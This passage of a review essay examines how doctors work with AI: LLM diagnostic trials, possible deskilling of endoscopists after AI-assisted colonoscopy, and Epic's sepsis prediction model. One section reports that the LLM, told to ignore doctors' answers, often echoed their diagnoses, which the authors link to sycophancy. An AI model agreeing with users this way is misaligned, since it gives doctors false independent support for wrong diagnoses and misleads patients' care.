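Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, because those who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. The ratings don't fully support this inference. Students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and a student whose ranking had changed could truthfully give a high rating whether the change was for better or worse. Asking whether the AI had improved or worsened their answer would have been a more direct test. The exercise does give teachers a valuable record of each student's answer before and after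 the AI, which they can use in a debriefing to show the 26 students where they abandoned a better answer.

### When the AI scores higher alone

Training doctors to doubt an AI makes sense if their doubts are usually well founded. Whether it makes sense is less clear when the AI is right more often than the doctor checking it.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 US doctors at the end of 2023. The doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score per case was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

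The researchers also ran the same cases through GPT-4 three times without the doctors, and its median score was 92%. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had therefore gained almost nothing from a system that scored well above them. All of those whose transcripts survived had used it, so failure to use it doesn't explain the result.

The doctors may have used the LLM badly. The researchers had developed their own prompt through repeated testing, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting, and seven of the 25 in the LLM group had used such a system at most once before. A doctor who asks only about the diagnosis already in mind may never see the better one. Or the doctors may have seen the right answer and rejected it. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

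### Consulting the AI first or second

*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in which doctors had most of the prompting done for them. They used a customised version of GPT-4 that analysed any case pasted into it and offered five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also produce a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with its own, with the disagreements marked and a critique of each diagnosis. Seventy US doctors used it between December 2024 and January 2025, on the same six cases as in the earlier trial.

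One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own answers. The other 43 doctors answered first using conventional resources, then pasted their answers and the case into the system. They could revise their answers after reading its response.

Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered on their own before consulting it scored 82%. Their initial answers, the unaided baseline, scored 75%. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement from 75% to 82% may come from returning to the case. The doctors might also have put less effort into their initial answers because they knew they would get help, but there is little sign of this, since 75% is close to what doctors without an LLM scored in the earlier trial.

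The three trials in which doctors had an LLM without planted errors give this picture:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (means) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

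The doctors in the last row scored close to the AI alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is indirect evidence that the doctors in the 2023 trial had mostly been using GPT-4 badly, because doctors who saw its full analysis adopted much of its advice. Everett and colleagues credit the design of their system, noting that GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. Experience with generative AI probably helped too, since only six of their 70 doctors had never used it.

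#### Whether a first answer protects the doctor

Doctors' overall scores differed by three points depending on whether they saw the AI first or second, a difference that chance could explain. The trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. But on the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

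This result counts somewhat against the advice that doctors should form their own opinion before consulting an AI. Doctors probably benefited from being swayed by this AI because it was usually right. The trial had no planted errors and did not report results separately for cases the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's output first could raise doctors' accuracy when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong.

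In that case, the better order depends on the AI's error rate. As an invented example, suppose doctors who see the AI's answer first are right in 95% of cases when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, while doctors who answer first are right in 90% and 50%. Seeing the AI's answer first then gives higher average accuracy as long as the AI errs in fewer than 20% of cases. At an error rate of 10%, it gives 88.5%, compared with 86% for answering first. Answering first can therefore help doctors catch errors and still lower their average accuracy. Goh and colleagues note that earlier studies of diagnostic aids also found that the effects depended on the stage at which doctors used them.

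Answering before they consulted the AI did not fully protect doctors from changing their answers for the worse. After the consultation, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by a single point. A doctor who keeps a record of the first answer can at least go back to it, which a doctor who saw the AI before forming an opinion cannot do.

The doctor's answers could also influence the AI's. The AI was told to ignore them in its own analysis, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor answered first, compared with 3% where the AI answered first. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. A doctor with a wrong diagnosis might therefore receive what looks like independent support for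 it. Software could prevent this by running the AI's analysis before the AI receives the doctor's answer, then showing the two together.

### Overriding correct advice

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* uses the name "fundamental theorem of informatics" for the claim that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. Two of the three trials in the table contradict this claim, and a small extension of the break-even calculation shows how that can happen.

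If the AI's error rate is p, the AI alone is right in 1 − p of cases. Doctors who review its answers are right in (1 − p)a + pb. The difference between the two is

pb − (1 − p)(1 − a)

where pb is the share of cases in which the doctor corrects an AI error, and (1 − p)(1 − a) is the share in which the doctor turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Review improves on the AI only when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers.

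In the first section's invented example, the AI made 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Doctors corrected 40 of them but changed 90 correct answers to wrong ones, so they finished with 850 right, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

The limit on spoiled answers gets tighter as the AI improves. The table assumes that doctors go on correcting 40% of its errors.

| AI errors per 1,000 | Errors corrected | Correct answers doctors can spoil before review lowers accuracy |
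|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10.0%) |
| 100 | 40 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
| 20 | 8 | 8 of 980 (0.8%) |

With 20 errors per 1,000, doctors have to leave more than 99% of the correct answers alone. Anything that makes them generally more suspicious, such as a lecture on AI's failings, could easily lead them to spoil more correct answers than they fix wrong ones. They need to doubt selectively, and a signal like the traffic light could help them do that if it works on natural errors.

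Some errors do far more harm than others, however, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether patients are safer. Doctors who corrected eight dangerous AI errors but introduced 20 trivial ones would lower average accuracy and still make patients safer. A hospital deciding how much doctors should override the AI would need to know which errors they catch as well as how many.

Giving up review would also have drawbacks that a single trial can't measure. Doctors who always defer may lose the skill they need for the exceptions, and it is still unclear whether they might one day have a legal duty to follow a more accurate AI. Under a more modest rule, doctors would override the AI freely when they have information it lacked, and seek another opinion when they disagree with it over the same facts. None of these trials tested such a rule.

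### Information missing from a written case

The AI's advantage in these trials may be larger than it would be on a ward, because a written case leaves out much of what a doctor contributes. Goh and colleagues based their six cases on real patients, but clinicians had already collected and summarised the history, examination and test results. Participants did not have to notice that a patient was avoiding a question or decide which test to order first. The doctor and the AI had the same information, so the doctor never had the best reason to override the AI, which is knowing a fact that it lacks.

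LLMs may also be unusually good at this format. Everett and colleagues point out that LLMs' training text often includes similar structured cases. The six cases had never been public, so the models can't have memorised them, but training on similar ones could still help. The researchers also left out very simple and exceedingly rare cases, and the AI might do better or worse on either.

The scoring could favour an LLM as well. The two US trials used a 19-point scale on which the final diagnosis was worth only two points. Most of the rest were for listing alternatives and the evidence for and against them. An LLM fills in every box at length, whereas a doctor with ten minutes might leave out evidence that seemed too obvious to mention. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though, because consulting the AI after making their own assessment raised doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and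 next steps by 14.9 percentage points, more than twice the improvement in their overall scores.

Some conditions of real practice could instead favour the LLM. Doctors in the trials worked without interruptions and knew that someone would grade their answers. A tired doctor at the end of a shift might score below 75%, while fatigue wouldn't affect an LLM. The LLM's advantage would depend partly on what the doctor typed in, since any symptom the doctor failed to ask about would be missing from its information too.

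An AI system can make errors even when a case is well prepared, and a doctor may be well placed to catch them. One participant noticed that the system described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The system corrected itself when the doctor objected. The doctor could catch the error because the case included the temperature. If it had been missing, only someone with access to the patient could have checked.

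## Endoscopists working without AI after using it routinely

To notice an AI's mistake, a doctor has to do part of the AI's task unaided, and may get less practice at that task once the AI is in daily use. The first real-world evidence that this might matter in medicine came from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist pushes a camera on a flexible tube to the far end of the large bowel, then withdraws it slowly while looking for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it.

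Polyp-detecting AI analyses live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and the endoscopist decides whether it is one. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) explains that a missed polyp may have been on the screen without the doctor recognising it, or out of the camera's view because of the shape of the bowel. The AI can only mark polyps that appear on the screen.

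The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The measure is crude, though, because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, and a tiny adenoma the same as a large one.

### Detection with the AI switched on

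Sánchez describes an early randomised trial of 685 patients in which Repici and colleagues found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were smaller than 10 mm. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

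Other results vary a good deal. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, reports a detection rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. But in a trial of 1,373 people summarised in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, endoscopists who already found adenomas in 53.9% of patients did no better with AI (54.7%). Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a system for three months and stopped using it because the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without.

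It is also unclear how much patients benefit from having the extra adenomas found. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancers or deaths. Endoscopists who use AI also remove more harmless polyps. The American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of the technology but decided to make no recommendation after heavy public comment, according to the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

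### A fall in unaided detection in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. It left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

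The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience. Working without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before its introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

The missing adenomas were probably small. The average number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Siddique points out that cancers and large polyps are easier to see.

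In the same three months, the detection rate was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Researchers running a standard trial would have attributed this gain of about three points to the AI, although the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may come from endoscopists doing worse in the comparison group. Zhou finds this hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

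The 25.3% detection rate with AI also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. According to a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, this AI product raises the detection rate by about a fifth. If the doctors had simply come to depend on the boxes, their rate should have been around 34% on days when the boxes were there. Instead, detection was lower than expected both with and without the AI. The doctors may have been searching less carefully on all days, but the patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find.

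### Other explanations for the fall

The mix of patients very likely changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. Most of the "after" period fell after that date. People from the waiting lists may have been at lower risk than the patients the centres saw in the autumn. The researchers could not fully adjust for this because they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

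A heavier workload could also explain the drop in detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas. However, those numbers cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. If the extra ones replaced screening appointments, the doctors may have been no busier overall. The study also had no records of how long doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

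The study also compared autumn with winter and included no centre without AI for comparison, so any other change over those months could have contributed. Zhou adds that the paper is unclear about whether the trial's random assignment covered everyone examined without AI after AI was introduced. If staff had steered higher-risk patients towards AI days, the rate without AI would have dropped, but that would not explain why the rate with AI was also low.

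Much of the fall came from a few centres and endoscopists. The two centres with the highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, fell by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. A centre that happened to do unusually well in the autumn would tend to fall back anyway, though Siddique takes these drops as a sign that the best performers lose most. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall fall would have been about two points instead of six. Still, most of the endoscopists had a lower rate after the introduction of AI, and only four had a higher one.

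Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Several people in this debate cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI. In a published letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov infer that endoscopists wait for the AI's boxes instead of searching the bowel wall systematically.

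Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves some of the polyp spotting to the AI can put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or classifying polyps. Van de Sande and colleagues don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. A doctor whose attention has drifted may need only a reminder, whereas one who has lost a skill needs retraining.

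Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori accept in their reply to the letters that the study was designed to generate hypotheses and that trials must first establish whether the effect is real.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. (Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.) Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

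| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI use ended than before it began. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in Poland was 0.69. The Norwegian data make a lasting loss of that size unlikely, but a smaller loss remains possible.

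The studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. Finally, AI never improved the experienced Norwegians' detection. If they paid little attention to the AI's boxes, they would not have come to rely on them.

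*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, describes a situation closer to the Polish one, because doctors at one Japanese centre worked both with and without AI for three years. The unaided detection rate improved among doctors who had started at 25% or higher and stayed about the same among the others. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may get better over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss of skill from using it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

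Nobody has yet reproduced the fall seen in Poland in another group of experienced endoscopists. A lasting loss of skill after a few months of using AI therefore seems unlikely to me, but a lapse in attention on days when the AI is off is still quite possible.

### Polyps that the AI misses

Unaided skill matters when the AI is unavailable, for instance after a cyber-attack, and when it is running normally but fails to mark a polyp. A doctor who finds fewer polyps unaided seems likely to notice fewer of those the AI misses. Budzyń and colleagues did not measure this, because they counted the adenomas that doctors found and had no record of the ones the AI left unmarked.

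An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 1,000 polyps appear on screen, the AI marks 900 of them, and the doctor accepts every correct mark. Suppose also that the share of polyps the doctor can recognise unaided falls by a fifth, about the same relative fall as in Poland, from 80% to 64%.

| | Found without AI | Found with AI | Found among the 100 the AI left unmarked |
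|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor recognises 80% | 800 | 980 | 80 |
| Doctor recognises 64% | 640 | 964 | 64 |

With this loss of skill, the doctor misses 160 more polyps without AI but only 16 more with it. A hospital that tracked only AI-assisted colonoscopies would see total detection fall from 98% to 96.4%. It could easily overlook that drop, even though the doctor had become a fifth worse at catching polyps the AI missed.

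Unmarked polyps may well be harder to recognise than others, although the example assumes they are equally easy. Sessile serrated lesions are flat growths that can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The Polish detection rate did not include them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that deskilling could be worse for these lesions because spotting them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

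The AI also can't make up for poor technique with the endoscope. Levartovsky and Kopylov point out that current systems don't warn endoscopists when they have left part of the bowel wall unexposed or withdrawn the endoscope too quickly. A doctor who grew careless about either would miss polyps with or without the AI.

Doctors can also miss what the AI leaves unmarked without having lost any skill. The NHS mammogram readers had very little experience with AI, and they missed nearly half of the unmarked cancers they would have found alone. A direct test in colonoscopy would need to separate lost skill or attention from automation bias. Researchers could show endoscopists recordings of polyps that the AI had actually failed to mark, with the AI display on and off, both before and after some months of routine use. A fall in detection with the display off would suggest lost skill or attention,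 and any extra fall with it on would be automation bias.

#### Whether the AI distracts from serious growths

In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East raise a different worry, that the boxes draw attention away from dangerous polyps to trivial ones. They noticed that the Japanese doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of 2,356 patients each.

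In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that these cancers averaged about 20 mm, so AI would have done little to help find them, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This seems right, but it weakens their own study. If hidden differences between patients can double the number of cancers, they could also obscure a change in adenoma detection. The reply also gives rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it for high-grade adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer. But the groups were the same size and the actual counts were 79 and 72, a much smaller gap.

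The pooled trials offer better evidence on this point. In 22 of them, with more than 19,000 patients, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without. On average, AI seems to help slightly in finding advanced growths, though some doctors may get distracted.

### Trainees who learn with AI

An experienced endoscopist who becomes less vigilant when using AI can return to old habits, but a trainee who always has AI on while learning might never develop them. Levartovsky and Kopylov fear that such trainees won't learn to search the way the best endoscopists do. A before-and-after study of experienced doctors can't detect this failure to acquire a skill, because they already have it.

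However, the most direct evidence suggests that training with AI may improve endoscopists' later performance without it. Orzeszko and colleagues compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%. They also took about a minute longer to withdraw the tube. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training may have taught them to look more carefully.

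The study included 6,000 patients but compared only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier work in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, two groups of three could easily differ by five points without any effect of AI. The study does show that three people trained with AI went on to perform well without it, so learning with the boxes doesn't inevitably leave a doctor dependent on them.

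The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists improved while using the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results after it was removed were about the same as before it was introduced. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the study could have missed a modest lasting benefit or loss. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, and complete beginners might respond differently.

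*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a pooled analysis of randomised trials, examines performance with the AI on. Such trials can justify giving trainees the AI to benefit their patients, but they can't show how well the trainees will perform without it.

### Working with the AI switched off

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and Siddique makes a similar suggestion. Switching it off for real patients can mean missing adenomas. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points, as in the pooled trials, a hospital that switches it off one day in five would miss adenomas in about 16 of every 1,000 patients, all of whom would have had at least one found with AI. Most of those adenomas would be small, and another colonoscopy might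 catch some of them later. Where AI doesn't improve detection, as at Stanford, switching it off does patients almost no harm, but there is little reason to have it.

No one has tested whether scheduled work without AI preserves skill, and the Polish study is discouraging. Doctors in the study did 1,382 colonoscopies after AI was introduced, 648 of them (nearly half) without it. If their detection fell because of AI, this much unaided work did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, especially on recordings of polyps that the AI missed, and no patient would have to go without AI.

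#### Tracking unaided performance

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with AI and without it separately. This makes sense for a whole department but works poorly for individual doctors. Over 100 colonoscopies, a doctor with a true detection rate of 28% could score from about 19% to 37% by chance. By a standard calculation, a hospital would need roughly 820 unaided colonoscopies from the same doctor before AI was introduced and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

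Those 820 later patients would have to be examined without AI. If detection is eight percentage points lower without it, about 66 of them would have no adenoma found when one would have been found with AI. That is a lot to ask of patients to check one doctor. A department could instead pool its doctors' results, as the Polish researchers did, or test individuals on recordings. Stanford's programme reports each endoscopist's withdrawal time as well as the detection rate, and a shorter withdrawal might be an earlier sign that an endoscopist is searching less carefully. None of these studies tested whether any kind of audit prevents a decline.

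#### Teaching the unaided task first

A training programme could also keep the AI off until trainees have learned to find polyps themselves. The less experienced Norwegians found polyps in 7.6 more patients per 100 with AI than before they started using it. At that rate, a trainee who did 500 colonoscopies without AI would find polyps in about 38 fewer patients than with it, although a supervisor watching the same screen would presumably find some of the missed polyps.

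Neither study of less experienced doctors supports accepting that harm to patients. Orzeszko's AI-trained doctors did better unaided than the conventionally trained ones, and the Norwegian doctors did no worse after using AI. But both studies are small, and neither compared starting trainees with AI to starting them without it. A trial could randomly assign new trainees to start with the AI on or off, give both groups the same number of supervised procedures, and then test them without AI and on polyps that the AI had failed to mark.

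## Errors that show only when many patients are counted

A hospital needs data from hundreds of colonoscopies to tell whether one endoscopist's detection rate has fallen. Errors in an AI model that scores every inpatient are similarly hard to notice, because the staff who respond to the scores see patients one at a time.

One such model predicts sepsis and comes from Epic Systems, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The first version, released in 2018, used test results, medicines and other data in the record to score each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and updated the score every 15 to 20 minutes.

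Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic recommended between 5 and 8. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the alerts worked in two emergency departments in Houston. If a patient's score had reached 6, a pop-up interrupted the doctor or nurse who opened that patient's chart. They then had to decide whether the patient might really be developing sepsis.

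### What one alert can teach a doctor

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Its AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. With the threshold at 6, the hospital stays divided up as follows:

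| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

A doctor who has responded to a few dozen alerts will have noticed that only about one in eight concerns a patient with sepsis, as the top row of this table shows. The miss rate depends on the row below, which counts the 1,709 patients who had sepsis but no alert. If there had been only 57 such patients, the model would have missed an excellent 6% of sepsis cases, and every alert on the ward would have looked exactly the same.

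A doctor could keep a private list of patients with sepsis and check whether each one had triggered an alert, but a short list would give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. Seven missed patients out of ten would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 35% to 93%. The doctor would also have to remember to add the patients who triggered no alert, who are easy to forget because nothing unusual happened on the screen. About one in 18 of the patients without an alert had sepsis.

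#### Alerts that arrive after the doctor has acted

Even the correct alerts can seem more useful than they are. Doctors often suspect sepsis and order tests or antibiotics before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the score rises because of those orders, the alert gives the doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the timing of the scores counted affects a sepsis model's apparent accuracy, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87 and the model caught 79% of sepsis cases. When they counted only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, the AUC was 0.62 and the model caught 38%. When they then removed every score that came after a doctor's first relevant order, such as a blood culture, the AUC fell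 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the model caught 20%.

Doctors on the ward see the alerts from all three periods mixed together. An alert for a patient who is already receiving antibiotics for suspected sepsis looks like a success, although it changes nothing. In Houston, about half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

### Epic's reply and a second version

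Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, which wants to check many patients. It said ordinary doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and each hospital should tune the model before use. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

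Changing the threshold would address only part of the criticism. A higher threshold would reduce the 6,128 false alerts, but it could only add to the 1,709 missed cases. The AUC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so changing the threshold can't raise it.

A better argument is the 183 patients who had sepsis, had not received antibiotics in good time and did trigger an alert. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts. That might be worthwhile if an alert takes a minute to check and the patient's life is at stake, but less so if doctors have stopped reading the alerts before the 38th.

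Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from how each defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

There is also evidence that the first model helped patients. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports that a study at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, found faster antibiotic treatment and better outcomes with Epic's sepsis warnings, without more harm from overtreatment. This is consistent with the Michigan result, because a model can miss most cases and still speed up treatment for some of the patients it flags, particularly if the hospital assigns someone to act on the alerts.

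#### Better scores, with large differences between hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and a newer international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

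| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The middle row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases, and the main change its doctors noticed would have been a welcome drop in false alerts.

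The 60% also leaves out some patients. The model can't score people reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share the model caught from 60% to about 42%. That would be harsh, since many of these patients were presumably clearly ill when they arrived, but a manager who reads "60%" could easily assume it covers everyone.

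False alerts remain common. Staff would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025.

### Testing a model before anyone sees its scores

The model's performance differed across the four sites in this study, even though each had retrained it. Patel and colleagues list AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the first version at nine hospitals that one research team studied. That version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital therefore can't judge very well from a good result elsewhere how the model will perform on its own patients.

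Five radiology societies give similar advice about AI tools that read images. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) recommend testing a model's accuracy on the population it will serve before introducing it, then watching for changes.

A hospital can do the first part by running the model silently. The software scores patients as they come in, but clinicians don't see the scores, and the hospital later compares the scores with what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues did this with the second Epic model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. They trained it on about 250,000 local visits and then ran it silently on another 198,494.

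Testing a model with its alerts hidden matters because live alerts can change the outcome used to judge their accuracy. Most of these studies count a case as sepsis only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient who was ill but didn't have sepsis then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their accuracy figures, although the number of sepsis cases didn't rise noticeably when the new model went live.

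#### How one model can have several accuracies

The Boston results show how much a model's measured performance depends on the definition of sepsis a hospital chooses. The same model, with the same scores, had an AUC of 0.89 by the definition used to train it, 0.94 by the one used for US quality reporting and 0.85 by one designed for public health surveillance.

The choice of patients made an even bigger difference. Among people admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. More than two-thirds of the visits in the full sample were by people who went home from the emergency department. Almost none of them had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below a septic patient. A doctor on a ward sees the admitted patients, who are harder to rank, and would be right to find the model less impressive than its headline figure suggests.

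Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the version without local training silently at three other hospitals in the Boston area and reported the results in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. When they counted each patient once, by the highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they went through the stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

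The second way is closer to what a nurse experiences over a shift. It also exposes a problem with muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, a popular remedy for too many alerts. With eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts were silencing later correct ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, so a hospital that follows their advice should first check in a silent run how many true alerts it would lose.

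### What to count once a model is in use

A silent run ends when the hospital switches the alerts on. Patients, staff habits and software all change afterwards, so someone has to keep counting. Three kinds of count are useful, but each can mislead.

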